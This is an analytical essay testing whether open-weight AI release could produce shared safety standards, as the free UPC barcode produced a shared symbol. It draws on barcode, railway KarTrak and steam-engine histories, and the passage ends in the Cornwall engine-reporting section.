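# Open-weight AI and the barcode precedent: does open release lead to shared safety standards?

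## What open release means for a barcode and for an AI model

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models. Supporters often claim that open release makes AI safer as well as cheaper, because many users will find a model's faults and developers will then fix them. The grocery barcode is a possible precedent. In 1973 the US grocery industry adopted the Universal Product Code (UPC), which was free of patents, and shops in most of the world came to read the same kind of symbol.

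Does the open release of advanced AI models lead to a similar agreement? The most important agreement would be on safety practices, which are the steps developers take to prevent harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or filtering its training data. Developers who publish their models might come to share ways of making them safe. Or publication might mainly enable more people to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Both could happen at once. Nobody seems to have argued the barcode comparison at length, so it is a hypothesis to test.

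### A number, a symbol and a scanner

A UPC is a twelve-digit number that identifies a product. The early digits stand for the company, the later ones for the item, and the last is a check digit. The printed symbol represents the number as dark bars and light spaces of varying width. A scanner shines light on the symbol, measures the reflected light and turns the widths back into digits. It then checks that three times the total of the digits in odd positions, plus the total of those in even positions, is a multiple of ten. For 012345678905 the sum is 60 + 30 = 90, so the number passes. The shop's computer then looks the number up in its own price file.

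The barcode holds a number but no price or product name, so someone who copies it gains only that number. It is valuable because the packer, the shop and the scanner maker all read it the same way.

### Weights, and what people do to them

A model's weights are numbers too, and there are a great many of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A developer sets them by training the model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Running the finished model is far cheaper. A user loads the weights into a computer's memory and starts a program called an inference engine. The engine splits the user's text into short units called tokens, then uses the weights in a long series of calculations to produce the first token of the answer.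 It repeats this process for each token after that.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta reports that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. People without such machines can pay a hosting company to run it for them. Meta cannot see how people use the model when they run it at home.

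Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The person doing it supplies examples of the output they want, then repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from them and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Bengio and colleagues mention models that people have adapted in this way for legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, because a model refuses to help with a weapon only if its developer trained it to refuse, and more training can undo that. This can happen by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals.

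Any such change produces a derivative model. People also make derivatives by merging two models, cutting parts out of one, or storing the weights at lower precision so that they fit on a smaller machine. The maker of a derivative can publish it too, which matters for misuse. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need no skill in removing safeguards if a professional team has already removed them and put the result online.

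### Five things that people call open

| Term | What the public gets | Who can still set terms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | The work or invention itself | Nobody | A book whose copyright has expired |
| Open standard | A published specification that anyone may follow | The body that maintains it | The UPC |
| Open-source software | Readable source code, with the right to use, change and share it | The copyright holder, through a licence with few conditions | Linux |
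| Open-weight AI | Trained weights, usually without training data or training code | The developer, through a licence | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
| Fully open AI | Weights, data and code, with no limits on use | In practice nobody | OLMo |

The UPC belongs in two rows because anyone may print the symbol, but a central body issues the company part of the number so that no two firms have the same one. Open-source software is usually not in the public domain. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Unbundling AI Openness* that copyright attaches to code automatically, so the author has to grant permission. They trace open-source practice to researchers who swapped code freely in the 1950s and 1960s. Companies later restricted access to their code, and Richard Stallman's GNU Project led the reaction in the 1980s.

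That history is why people use the term "open source" for AI, but it fits badly. A program's source code is most of what another programmer needs to rebuild it. An AI model has several components, including data, weights, code and documentation, and Nobel and colleagues argue that each can be more or less open independently of the others. Most models that the press calls open source fall short of the term because their developers withhold the training data and training code, and their licences often restrict use. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example of both. Licences differ even within one company. Meta gave its small model Muse Glimmer a "permissive" licence in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October with what Meta calls limited commercial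 terms. There is also no single agreed definition of open-source AI, and Tse and colleagues cite rival attempts from the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation.

Releasing only a model's weights keeps part of the developer's safety practice closed. Someone who has only the weights cannot repeat the training or look through the data to check the developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous material.

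### What leaves the developer's hands

The barcode gave shops and suppliers a common way to identify products. A shop that adopted it alone, with no suppliers printing it, would have gained almost nothing, so the grocery industry had to agree on a standard before anyone benefited. An AI developer who publishes weights releases a model that already works, and a person who downloads it gets nearly all of its use on the first day without needing anyone else's agreement. The pressure that pushed grocers towards one standard is therefore much weaker for open-weight AI.

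Release is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The barcode was also hard to withdraw once every till depended on it, but nobody had much reason to withdraw it, since the worst result of a misplaced barcode is a wrong price.

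Hardware sets some limit on who can use an open model. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Meta's pair of desktop computers weakens their argument about running a model, but fine-tuning one of that size is still more demanding.

### The hypothesis as a chain

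Open release can produce shared safety practice the way the barcode produced a shared symbol only if six things happen, each leading to the next.

1. Free access: anyone can get the model at little or no cost.
2. Many adopters: a large number of people and firms build on it.
3. A common format: they use files and software that work together. Meta listed seven inference engines that could run Muse Spark Open at its release, a sign that this step is well advanced.
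4. Faults found in use: adopters notice what goes wrong. A bad barcode fails at the till in front of a cashier. A model's fault may come to light only when someone looks for it, and that person may prefer to exploit it.
5. Faults corrected for everyone: a repair reaches the copies already in use.
6. Shared safety practice: developers turn what they have learned into common procedures for the next release.

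The first three steps are equally consistent with a shared standard and with misuse, because both depend on cheap, popular, compatible models. Evidence of wide adoption therefore cannot show which outcome open release leads to, and the answer has to come from the later steps.

Step four has reasonable support in principle. Bengio and colleagues judge that a wider pool of testers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone finds a harmful flaw. Step five seems the weakest. The company that hosts a closed model can repair it for all its users at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version, which users may not adopt. Open-source software has the same problem, but most of its users want the patch because the flaw endangers them. When the flaw is that a model will help an attacker, the attacker has good reason to keep the old copy. Step six needs separate support,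 because a downloaded model contains the results of safety training but not the procedure that produced them.

### Four tests of convergence

Almost any safety document could count as convergence unless the term is defined first. The four tests below were made for this comparison and do not come from a published source.

A safety practice is a shared standard only if most releases at or near the frontier follow it. Frontier models are the best general-purpose models of their time. A step that two careful developers take and a dozen others skip is not a shared standard.

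Another test is whether developers follow a safety standard in comparable ways, and three releases from 2026 show why it is needed. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company ran internal evaluations of its model Inkling, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to draw out its worst-case abilities. Meta stated that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. The Chinese company Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. All three companies did something before release, which is encouraging for the first test. But while a barcode works across shops because their scanners read the same symbol, these accounts give an outsider no common measure for ranking the three models by risk.

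The hardest of the four conditions is probably that the practice survives in derivative models. Tse and colleagues write that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. A practice that protects only the original file covers only some of the models people run.

One test is whether developers revise the practice when it fails. Somebody has to notice the failure and change the procedure, and other developers have to adopt the change. Tse and colleagues promise to update their own list of risks as evidence comes in, which would count towards this test once other developers did the same in response to the same failure.

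### Who has argued for openness and who has warned against it

The best-known case for openness as a route to safety came from a July 2024 letter by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Nobel and colleagues quote his statement that "open source is necessary for a positive AI future" and list better security among the benefits he expected. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). On August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he returned to his earlier argument, writing that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find the weaknesses and everyone can easily upgrade. Those are steps four and five of the chain, and the ease of upgrading is the part that carries over least well to weights. Meta has been more cautious in practice than the essay. According to Kitson (2026),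 in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the company is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

A broader coalition made a similar case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 that had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because outsiders can examine open models, while closed models can fail without outsiders noticing. They compare open models to open-source software and do not mention barcodes. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reads the letter as an attempt to head off US restrictions. Many signatories sell chips or hosting for open models,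 which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere. Google and OpenAI signed although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models are a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. By late September Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattack because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about openness in AI development generally. He thought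 it might tighten the race between developers until one could win only by skipping every safety measure that took time or reduced performance.

Several parties take positions in between. Thinking Machines Lab proposed on July 31, 2026 that developers widen access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source as well as security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the safety organisation Concordia AI jointly wrote a framework (Tse et al., 2026) that recommends that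 developers suspend an open release when a model crosses set red lines.

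## How the barcode became a standard: the historical record

The large grocery firms committed in writing to a common product code in the spring of 1971, almost two years before anyone chose the symbol that IBM gave away. The order was therefore closer to agreement first and free access later, whereas we would expect the opposite if open release had produced the shared symbol.

### An idea with no industry behind it

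In the late 1940s a supermarket manager asked a dean at the Drexel Institute of Technology in Philadelphia for a way to get shoppers through his store faster. The dean wasn't interested, but a graduate student named Bernard Silver overheard and told Joseph Woodland, a recent graduate. In Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Bar Code*, Woodland recalls sitting on Miami Beach, thinking about Morse code. He pulled four fingers through the sand and saw that lines could be wide or narrow, just as signals could be long or short. The two men filed for a patent in 1949. Their preferred version bent the lines into circles, like a bull's-eye, so that a machine could read them from any angle. They got the patent in 1952 and sold it to the electronics maker Philco for $15,000. The patent later passed to RCA and expired in 1969, according to GS1 UK's *The history of the barcode*.

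From 1969 anyone could use the bull's-eye without paying for that patent, but this did not produce a standard. The laser, invented in 1960, already gave scanners a good enough light source, but grocers had not agreed on a number for the bars to represent.

Grocers certainly had a motive to agree on a standard product number. Gerena (2014), in *Reading Between the Lines*, describes a trade that kept less than a penny of each dollar of sales after tax, with checkout wages a large part of its costs. Inflation added to the work because stores had to replace price stickers whenever prices changed. Working groups from the manufacturers' and food chains' associations tried to settle on a number during the 1960s. The manufacturers wanted ten digits, five for the company and five for the item numbers they already used. The retailers wanted five in all, because clerks would have to key them in. Patents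 played no part in the dispute. Tom Wilson, then a McKinsey consultant, recalled that the two sides would meet, argue and go home.

### Ten executives and a written promise

In 1968 Clarence Adamy, who ran the National Association of Food Chains, asked McKinsey what a solution would take. McKinsey wanted $100,000 for the first phase, which the association didn't have. Adamy and the heads of five other trade associations then set up a committee of ten senior executives from manufacturing, distribution and retail. The committee first met in August 1970, at a hotel near Chicago's O'Hare airport, and hired McKinsey.

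Barry Franz of Procter & Gamble thought the group succeeded because of who its members were. All ten ran companies, while earlier groups had relied on technical experts who had no power to settle anything. Seven months later, the ten had agreed on a ten-digit code, which was in effect the manufacturers' format, with a central authority to assign the half that identified the company.

In April and May 1971, before there was a symbol to show anyone, two McKinsey consultants presented the code to dozens of trade groups and met the industry's top executives one by one to ask for written commitments. The last confirmations arrived the night before Burt Gookin, the chief executive of Heinz, spoke at a convention in Dallas and urged the whole industry to adopt the code. Manufacturers had a defensive reason to sign because, as *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) explains, they feared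 that without an industry standard each big chain would force its own symbol on them.

Meanwhile a subcommittee under Alan Haberman, who ran a Massachusetts supermarket chain, began looking for the symbol. Seven companies competed in the final contest, including RCA, IBM, Singer and Pitney Bowes. The subcommittee required that the symbol take up no more than 1.5 square inches of the package. Printers had to produce it on the presses they already had, some of which dated from the First World War. A scanner had to read it in any orientation, with the package moving at up to 100 inches a second.

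RCA was the favourite. It had a working bull's-eye system in a Kroger supermarket in Cincinnati from July 1972, while IBM at first had nothing to demonstrate. George Laurer, the IBM engineer who designed the winning symbol, recalls that his manager told him to prepare a presentation supporting the bull's-eye and then went on holiday (Laurer, in *AIDC Memoirs*). Laurer thought that printers could never produce circles accurately enough, so he designed a rectangular symbol and presented that instead.

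A rectangular symbol is harder to make readable from any angle, so Laurer divided it into two halves. Mirrors turn the scanner's single line of light into an X, and one arm of the X needs to cross only one half of the symbol at a time. Each digit in the left half has an odd number of dark units and each digit in the right half has an even number, so the scanner can tell which half it has read and join the two in the right order.

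Researchers at the Battelle Institute in Ohio tested the prototypes, and scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appraised the rival symbols. Grocery manufacturers took their packages to IBM's laboratory in Raleigh to make sure they would scan. RCA saw that it might lose and threatened to leave the barcode business. Frith writes in *How we almost ended up with a bull’s-eye bar code* that the committee worried until the end that rejecting RCA would slow adoption. On March 30, 1973, Haberman asked the members how sure they were of their choice. They all said about 90%, and the committee chose IBM's symbol.

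The committee reached its decision two years and seven months after its first meeting. On June 26, 1974, a cashier at Marsh Supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned a pack of Wrigley's chewing gum. Only 27 items had UPC codes by then, according to the trade chronology in *The History of Automatic Identification* (Allais, 2015). Marsh's staff had spent the previous night putting barcodes on hundreds of other items.

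### What was free and what was not

IBM did not try to patent the symbol. Laurer said the company wanted nothing to slow its use: "We gave it to the industry." IBM also hoped to sell checkout equipment, and every package with a barcode gave shops another reason to buy a scanner.

His manager, Paul McEnroe, however, told Breen in an interview, *The Man Who Invented a Technology Used Billions of Times a Day*, that companies had to agree to donate their codes to the public domain before the committee would accept them. Both accounts could be true, since IBM may have been willing to donate its code as well as required to. But both men were recalling events from decades earlier, and McEnroe was promoting a book. Neither Gerena nor Frith mentions such a condition.

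If McEnroe is right, organised customers demanded a free symbol as a condition of adopting it, so the barcode's openness was a product of the agreement. An AI developer, by contrast, decides alone whether to publish a model and under what licence.

Most other parts of the system cost money. Each manufacturer paid a one-time fee for its company prefix, from a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000 depending on its revenue. These fees funded the central register of numbers. Manufacturers also had to redesign their labels and sometimes buy better printing equipment.

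The shops had to spend much more. Basker and Simcoe cite an estimate of $300,000, in 1982 dollars, for an early scanning system in a multi-lane supermarket. The machines were also proprietary. Eastman's *Brief History of Barcode Scanning* reports that inventors in the industry either patented their work or kept it secret, so little technical information reached the journals. NCR and Spectra-Physics jointly developed the scanner used at Marsh, and Spectra-Physics held the patent. Symbol Technologies later held such strong patents on handheld laser scanners that rivals invented one without a trigger to get around them.

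The grocery industry therefore opened the part everyone had to share and left the machines to competition. This may be a better arrangement than opening everything, because scanner makers still had a reason to invest. It also makes the barcode a precedent for an open interface, which is only one of the things people get with model weights.

Companies faced patent claims even over the part that was free. The inventor Jerome Lemelson had applied for patents in the 1950s, then kept the applications alive and added to them for more than thirty years. He and later his foundation used the resulting patents to demand fees from companies that used barcodes or machine vision. According to Allais, twelve Japanese car companies paid $100 million for a licence in 1993. In April 1999 the foundation sued 438 retailers and manufacturers in a single day. Weiss, in *Bar-Code License Covers Customers*, cited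 legal experts' estimates that the total had reached more than 600 licensees and about $1 billion by July 2001.

The makers of the scanning equipment challenged Lemelson's patents in court. FindLaw's *Prosecution Laches* recounts that on January 23, 2004, a federal judge in Nevada ruled key Lemelson patents unenforceable under prosecution laches, the doctrine that an applicant can lose patent rights by delaying too long. He also found the disputed claims invalid and not infringed. The appeals court upheld the laches ruling in September 2005 (Lourie, 2005) and two months later extended it to every claim in the 14 patents. IBM could give up its own rights in the symbol, but it couldn't promise users that nobody else would demand payment. The barcode was already widespread when the big lawsuits came, so the fees cost its users money but did little to stop its spread.

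### How rapid was it?

The industry agreed on the standard quickly but was slow to put it to use. By mid-1975, half of the items in a supermarket, by volume, carried a UPC symbol from the manufacturer, but only thirty stores were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered, while shops had 78 scanner installations. Registration was cheap and covered up to 100,000 products, which explains much of the gap. Brown, who worked for the body that issued the manufacturers' prefixes, recalled in a 2001 encyclopedia article that *Business Week* had run a piece on "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed".

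Basker and Simcoe estimate that about 8% of US grocery stores had a checkout scanner by 1984, while Allais gives 62% for 1989. Scanning spread in those five years, but most of the difference comes from what each source counts as a grocery store. Basker and Simcoe divide 10,000 installations by the 121,049 grocery establishments in the 1982 census, which include small shops. Allais counts 17,180 stores with scanners. If that is 62% of the total, the total is only about 27,700, so Allais must be counting only supermarkets.

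Dividing each count by both totals gives a fairer picture. The number of stores changed from year to year, so the shares are approximate.

| Year | Stores with scanners | Share of all grocery stores (121,049) | Share of supermarkets (about 27,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 78 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1984 | about 10,000 | 8% | 36% |
| 1989 | 17,180 | 14% | 62% |

Allais also writes that nearly half of all supermarkets had scanners within a decade of the first one, but that is hard to reconcile with 10,000 installations, and a third is more likely. Either way, most supermarkets were still keying in prices by hand ten years after the industry adopted its standard.

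McKinsey had calculated that scanning would pay for itself only once manufacturers had marked at least 75% of their goods and at least 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners. Neither side wanted to spend money until the other had. The US Food and Drug Administration inadvertently helped in 1973 by requiring new nutritional information on many processed foods. Manufacturers that had to redesign their labels anyway could add a barcode at little extra cost.

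More than 90% of grocery products carried barcodes by 1980, which was above McKinsey's threshold. Scanner adoption began to accelerate only around 1981 and passed 8,000 stores a few years later. This fits poorly with the view that each side was simply waiting for the other, because shops continued to hold back after manufacturers had added barcodes.

Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, concludes that profitability, "not coordination problems", held shops back from installing scanners. She matched records of scanner installations to census data on individual stores and found that early scanners raised labour productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years, a small gain against the fixed cost.

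Other factors made scanners even less profitable. By 1976, after labour unions and consumer advocates had campaigned together, six states required supermarkets with scanners to keep a price sticker on every item. These laws eliminated one of the two main savings McKinsey had promised. Borrowing was also expensive in the late 1970s, and early scanners had trouble reading damaged or wet labels. The shops that bought them tended to be in richer areas, where customers would pay for a quicker checkout. Better machines in the 1980s brought savings that shops in poorer areas could use.

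### Buyers who could insist

Department stores and clothing shops offer a rough comparison, because they had no UPC of their own in the 1970s. Richard Meyers sold a green, black and white barcode for the cash-register company NCR in those years. His memoir (Meyers, in *AIDC Memoirs*) describes a market full of proprietary codes, with each maker hoping that a special code would sell more of its equipment. NCR's printer cost $10,000, and retailers were used to paying $200 or $300. Meyers came to believe that no code would spread widely until companies put their codes in the public domain.

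His view deserves some weight because he was there. But the proprietary codes differed from the UPC in two ways at once, since their owners kept control of them and no committee had united the trade behind any of them. A free code was not certain to win either. In 1976, when the UPC was already free, the National Retail Merchants Association chose a machine-readable typeface called OCR-A instead, and the association took ten years to switch to the UPC.

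By then large retailers had begun to require barcodes from their suppliers. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put one on every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Registrations for UPC prefixes cluster in 1983, which is consistent with widespread adoption by general-merchandise suppliers around then. Some big chains later imposed heavy fines for labels that wouldn't scan, and Meyers says suppliers didn't see the point of checking their printing until they faced those fines. Matthew Becker, in *Interop Case Study #2* (2012), writes that large retailers "used their considerable weight to coerce suppliers into implementation".

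In 1981 the US Department of Defense told its suppliers to put barcodes on all incoming shipments. This mandate often appears in accounts of how the UPC became a standard, though it was for a different code, Code 39, which can hold letters as well as digits. The car industry adopted Code 39 two years later. These mandates are good evidence that a big customer can make its suppliers use a standard, but they did not directly help the UPC.

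The symbol spread abroad with a small change. In 1976, European countries adopted their own version, to which Laurer had added a thirteenth digit to identify the country. Many countries translated the specification and gave it a local name. The grocery committee had expected fewer than 10,000 companies ever to use the code, but by 2001 Brown counted more than a million in over 100 countries.

### Measuring the pull of other users

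A product has a network effect when each user gains from other people's use of it. The barcode seems to have one, but fashion or falling costs could also make firms adopt a code at about the same time. To separate these explanations, Basker and Simcoe used records on about 779,300 US manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. They matched the lists of companies that had registered for a UPC prefix to confidential census files, which gave each firm's industry, size and age.

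Ideally they would have asked whether a manufacturer was more likely to register once its customers had scanners. Nobody has good data on scanners outside groceries, so they used an indirect measure. A company that cans fruit sells through grocers, and so do makers of salad dressing, tobacco companies and magazine publishers. If those other suppliers have registered, the grocers they share probably have scanners or soon will. Basker and Simcoe call the measure channel adoption. For an industry j it is

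channel adoption = Σᵣ sⱼᵣ × (Σₘ uᵣₘ × aₘ), with m ≠ j

Here sⱼᵣ is the share of industry j's sales made through shops of type r, and uᵣₘ is the share of those shops' revenue from industry m's products. aₘ is the share of industry m's workers whose employers have registered. Suppose an industry makes 80% of its sales through grocers and 20% through chemists, and the inner sum is 0.5 for grocers and 0.1 for chemists. Its channel adoption is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The inner sum excludes the firm's own industry so that a wave of registrations among fruit canners, for example, can't be mistaken for the effect of scanners in shops.

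They then estimated how a firm's chance of registering in a given year varied with channel adoption. They compared firms of the same age in the same year, controlling for size and for whether the firm owned any shops or wholesalers. Firms left the sample once they registered. The estimated coefficient is 0.0276, so an increase of one standard deviation in channel adoption (0.121) is associated with a 0.33 percentage point higher chance of registering that year. The average chance was 0.34% a year, so a firm with that much more channel adoption had a chance of about 0.67%, roughly double the average.

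Barcodes may have been cheaper or more useful in some industries than in others. When Basker and Simcoe controlled for fixed differences between industries and for each industry's growth, the coefficient fell to 0.0196. The same multiplication then gives a rise from 0.34% to about 0.58%, which is still a large effect and probably the safer figure to quote.

They also found almost no sign that firms were just copying their neighbours. A manufacturer was about as likely to register whether or not other manufacturers in its postal area had done so, whatever they made. A maker of salad dressing gains nothing directly from a barcode on another firm's tin of peaches, so the most natural link between the two firms is a shop that sells both products.

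A chain might have influenced its suppliers in two ways, though. It could install scanners, which made barcodes useful, or it could require barcodes, as Kmart did by letter. Either would lead its suppliers to register at around the same time, so this measure can't separate the two. Basker and Simcoe also found that, compared with similar firms that never registered, a manufacturer's employment rose by about 10% in the year it registered and by another 10% over the next two years, while its productivity hardly changed. Registration may have brought in orders, but they think it equally likely that a surge in orders led firms to register. In either case, the barcode seems to have been something a manufacturer needed to supply the large chains.

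This evidence does not measure the effect of free access. The symbol was free for every firm in every year of the data, so free access can't be compared with a licence fee, either across firms or over time. The coefficients would look the same whether free access was essential to all of these registrations or to very few of them.

### The golden chicken

The industry also agreed to limit barcode errors, which is the nearest thing in the barcode's history to a safety standard. The specification allowed fewer than 1 in 20,000 items to be misread without the equipment detecting the error. Laurer traces this limit to a check on human cashiers, in which researchers stood outside supermarkets and offered people with large orders $10 to let them compare the goods with the receipt. The cashiers made mistakes on about 1% of items. The committee thought that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough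 of an improvement to justify the whole system, and it set the limit twenty times lower to be safe.

To win the contest, a symbol had to meet this limit, among other conditions. The customers measured the existing error rate and then decided what counted as good enough, before there was anything to release.

IBM predicted that its system would do ten times better than the limit. Shoppers then began to find meat scanned at absurd prices, which the trade called the "Golden Chicken" and the "Platinum Pork". The check digit catches any single wrong digit but can miss a pair of them. If a scanner misreads 012345678905 as 013045678905, one change adds three to the weighted sum and the other subtracts three, so the total is still 90 and the code passes. On a tin of soup such an error usually does no harm, because the wrong number probably matches nothing in the shop's price file. Meat lacked this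 protection, which nobody had thought much about. Packages of meat vary in weight, so their barcodes, unlike most, carry the price itself. The wrong digits may therefore be the price, and the till had no check to reject one as high as $99.99 a pound.

Customers would forgive a cashier for being off by a few cents, but they did not forgive a machine for these errors, which attracted attention across the country. A technical committee of the code's governing body took up the problem in 1975. David Savir, a colleague of Laurer's at IBM, worked out a formula that turned one of the digits describing the meat into a check digit for the price alone. The governing board approved the change in March 1976. Laurer attributes the near elimination of the errors to the new digit, better printing, better scanners and software that flagged unlikely prices.

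The case for open models depends on this kind of repair, which was easy here for three reasons. The person harmed by the fault saw it on the receipt and had every reason to complain. One body had the authority to change the rule for everyone. And the faulty labels were soon out of use, because a shop sells or throws out its chicken within days and the next label can follow the new rule. Downloaded model weights, however, can stay in use indefinitely.

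Other parts of quality control took much longer. The Uniform Code Council did not publish a quality specification for the printed UPC symbol until 1994, twenty-one years after the industry chose the symbol.

### Which causes mattered

Several factors helped the barcode become a standard: the committee could speak for the industry, the symbol was free, the food regulator happened to change its labelling rules, computers became cheaper, and Kmart and Walmart pressured their suppliers to use it. We can't tell from this one success how much each factor mattered.

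The failures and delays are more informative. The working groups of the 1960s made no progress even though no patent blocked them, and the expiry of the bull's-eye patent in 1969 changed nothing by itself. IBM's symbol was as free to use in 1975 as in 1985, so free access can't explain why scanning was rare in 1975 and common in 1985. In the grocery trade, then, free access was not enough on its own. It also wasn't necessary for every part of the system, since scanning spread despite patents on scanners.

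It is less clear whether the symbol itself had to be free. Laurer and Meyers both thought so, and a licence fee would have given reluctant manufacturers another excuse to wait. But the same manufacturers paid thousands of dollars for prefixes without much protest. Because ten chief executives backed the symbol and the promises were already signed, it might have done nearly as well with a modest fee.

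Choosing the UPC as a precedent also introduces a bias, because people write histories of it because it worked. The railways introduced a barcode in 1967 and gave it up in the 1970s, and far fewer people have heard of it. If we study only the codes that shops still scan, every feature of the UPC looks like a reason for its success.

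## Other technologies opened to everyone: comparison cases and natural experiments

The American railways agreed on a barcode in twenty months, while the grocers took thirty-one. Trackside Treasure (2018), a railway enthusiast's blog, dates the railway association's committee to January 1966 and its choice of a standard to September 1967. But the railways gave up their barcode within about ten years, after nearly every freight car in the country had one.

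### Labels that nobody washed

A freight car often travels over several companies' tracks, and in the 1960s railways regularly had cars they could not locate. The Association of American Railroads chose KarTrak, a system made by the electronics company Sylvania. Each side of a car carried a label with thirteen reflective blocks in red, blue, white and black. As the train passed, a scanner beside the track swept light over the label and read the car's owner and number from the reflected colours.

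KarTrak was tested for seven years before the railways put it to use, according to the federal judge Garrity (1974) in *Sylvania Electric Products, Inc. v. Brainerd*, so haste was not the problem. The association could also order owners to label their cars, a power the grocery committee lacked. About 90% of cars had labels by 1975.

Smith (2017), in *Right Track, Wrong Station*, reports that railways bought only about 400 scanners between 1967 and 1975, though the market could have taken more than 10,000. The association required the label, which the railways had wanted to cost a dollar or less, but let each company decide whether to buy scanners. Wiseman, Ingrao and Cracker, in *Optical ACI*, put the price of one scanner system at $40,000 to $54,000. As in the grocery trade, the cheap labels spread years before the expensive scanners.

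Wiseman and his co-authors were government engineers trying to rescue KarTrak in the late 1970s. Its makers had designed it to read 99.5% of new or well-kept labels, but the national average had fallen to about 80%. Brown blames the way freight cars bounced as they passed the scanner, while Allais blames poor upkeep of the labels. The engineers' evidence favours Allais. Some railways that carefully washed the labels on their own fleets reported reading more than 95% of them, even though their cars presumably bounced as much as other railways' cars.

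Some owners didn't wash their cars' labels because they paid for the cleaning, while the benefit went to whichever railway scanned the label, often a different company. The association told repair shops to check labels whenever a car came in, about once every two years, but too few did. Many of the readings also went unused. Smith describes scanners that were not connected to any computer and only printed lists, which piled up until people stopped looking at them.

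In January 1974 Garrity, ruling on a patent dispute, still thought KarTrak "sufficiently accurate to satisfy the high demands of the railroad industry", but he had little reason to investigate dirty labels. Meanwhile, the railways were waiting for better scanners before buying any, and the manufacturers saw too few sales to justify developing them. The government engineers thought they could cut the price to $27,000 and read at least 6% more labels, but by then the railways had lost patience. After spending an estimated $150 million, the railways voted about five to one to drop the requirement.

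The failure also hurt later systems. In 1984, Armstrong's *Breakthrough in Vehicle Identification* still described the damage that unreliable optical systems had done to the reputation of automatic car identification. Radio tags, which don't need a clean surface, eventually solved the reliability problem and reached 99.9% accuracy in a 1988 trial.

KarTrak was a commercial product, so its history isn't evidence of what free access does. It is more useful for studying the later steps from open release to shared safety practice. The railways had a common format and found the fault, but no one could get the repair to 1.7 million freight cars whose owners had little to gain from it. An open-weight developer doesn't even have an association that can order people to install a safer version.

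### Better engines, then safer boilers

James Watt patented the separate condenser for steam engines in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. His engine burned much less coal than its predecessors. In Cornwall, where mines had to ship their coal in, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the fuel they saved.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that James Watt's patent held back the steam engine, including the high-pressure kind. Watt opposed high pressure because he distrusted the boilers of his day, so on this view his monopoly was also an accidental safety measure. George Selgin and John Turner dispute this in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011). Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine released its used steam into the air and needed no condenser, so Watt's patent didn't cover its central idea. Selgin and Turner think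 the patent may even have encouraged engineers to look for a design that avoided it. At about the same time, Oliver Evans was developing high-pressure engines in the United States, where Watt's British patent had no force. The claim that the patent delayed high pressure by decades therefore looks weak, though Watt's readiness to sue may have discouraged some people.

What happened in Cornwall after 1800 is clearer. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes a slack period in which engines got worse because Boulton and Watt had left and mines neglected maintenance. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers asked a fellow manager, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on their pumping engines. It gave each engine's design and its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Anyone could now see which engines did best and copy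 them. The average duty rose from roughly 20 million in the early 1810s to nearly 50 million by the late 1830s.

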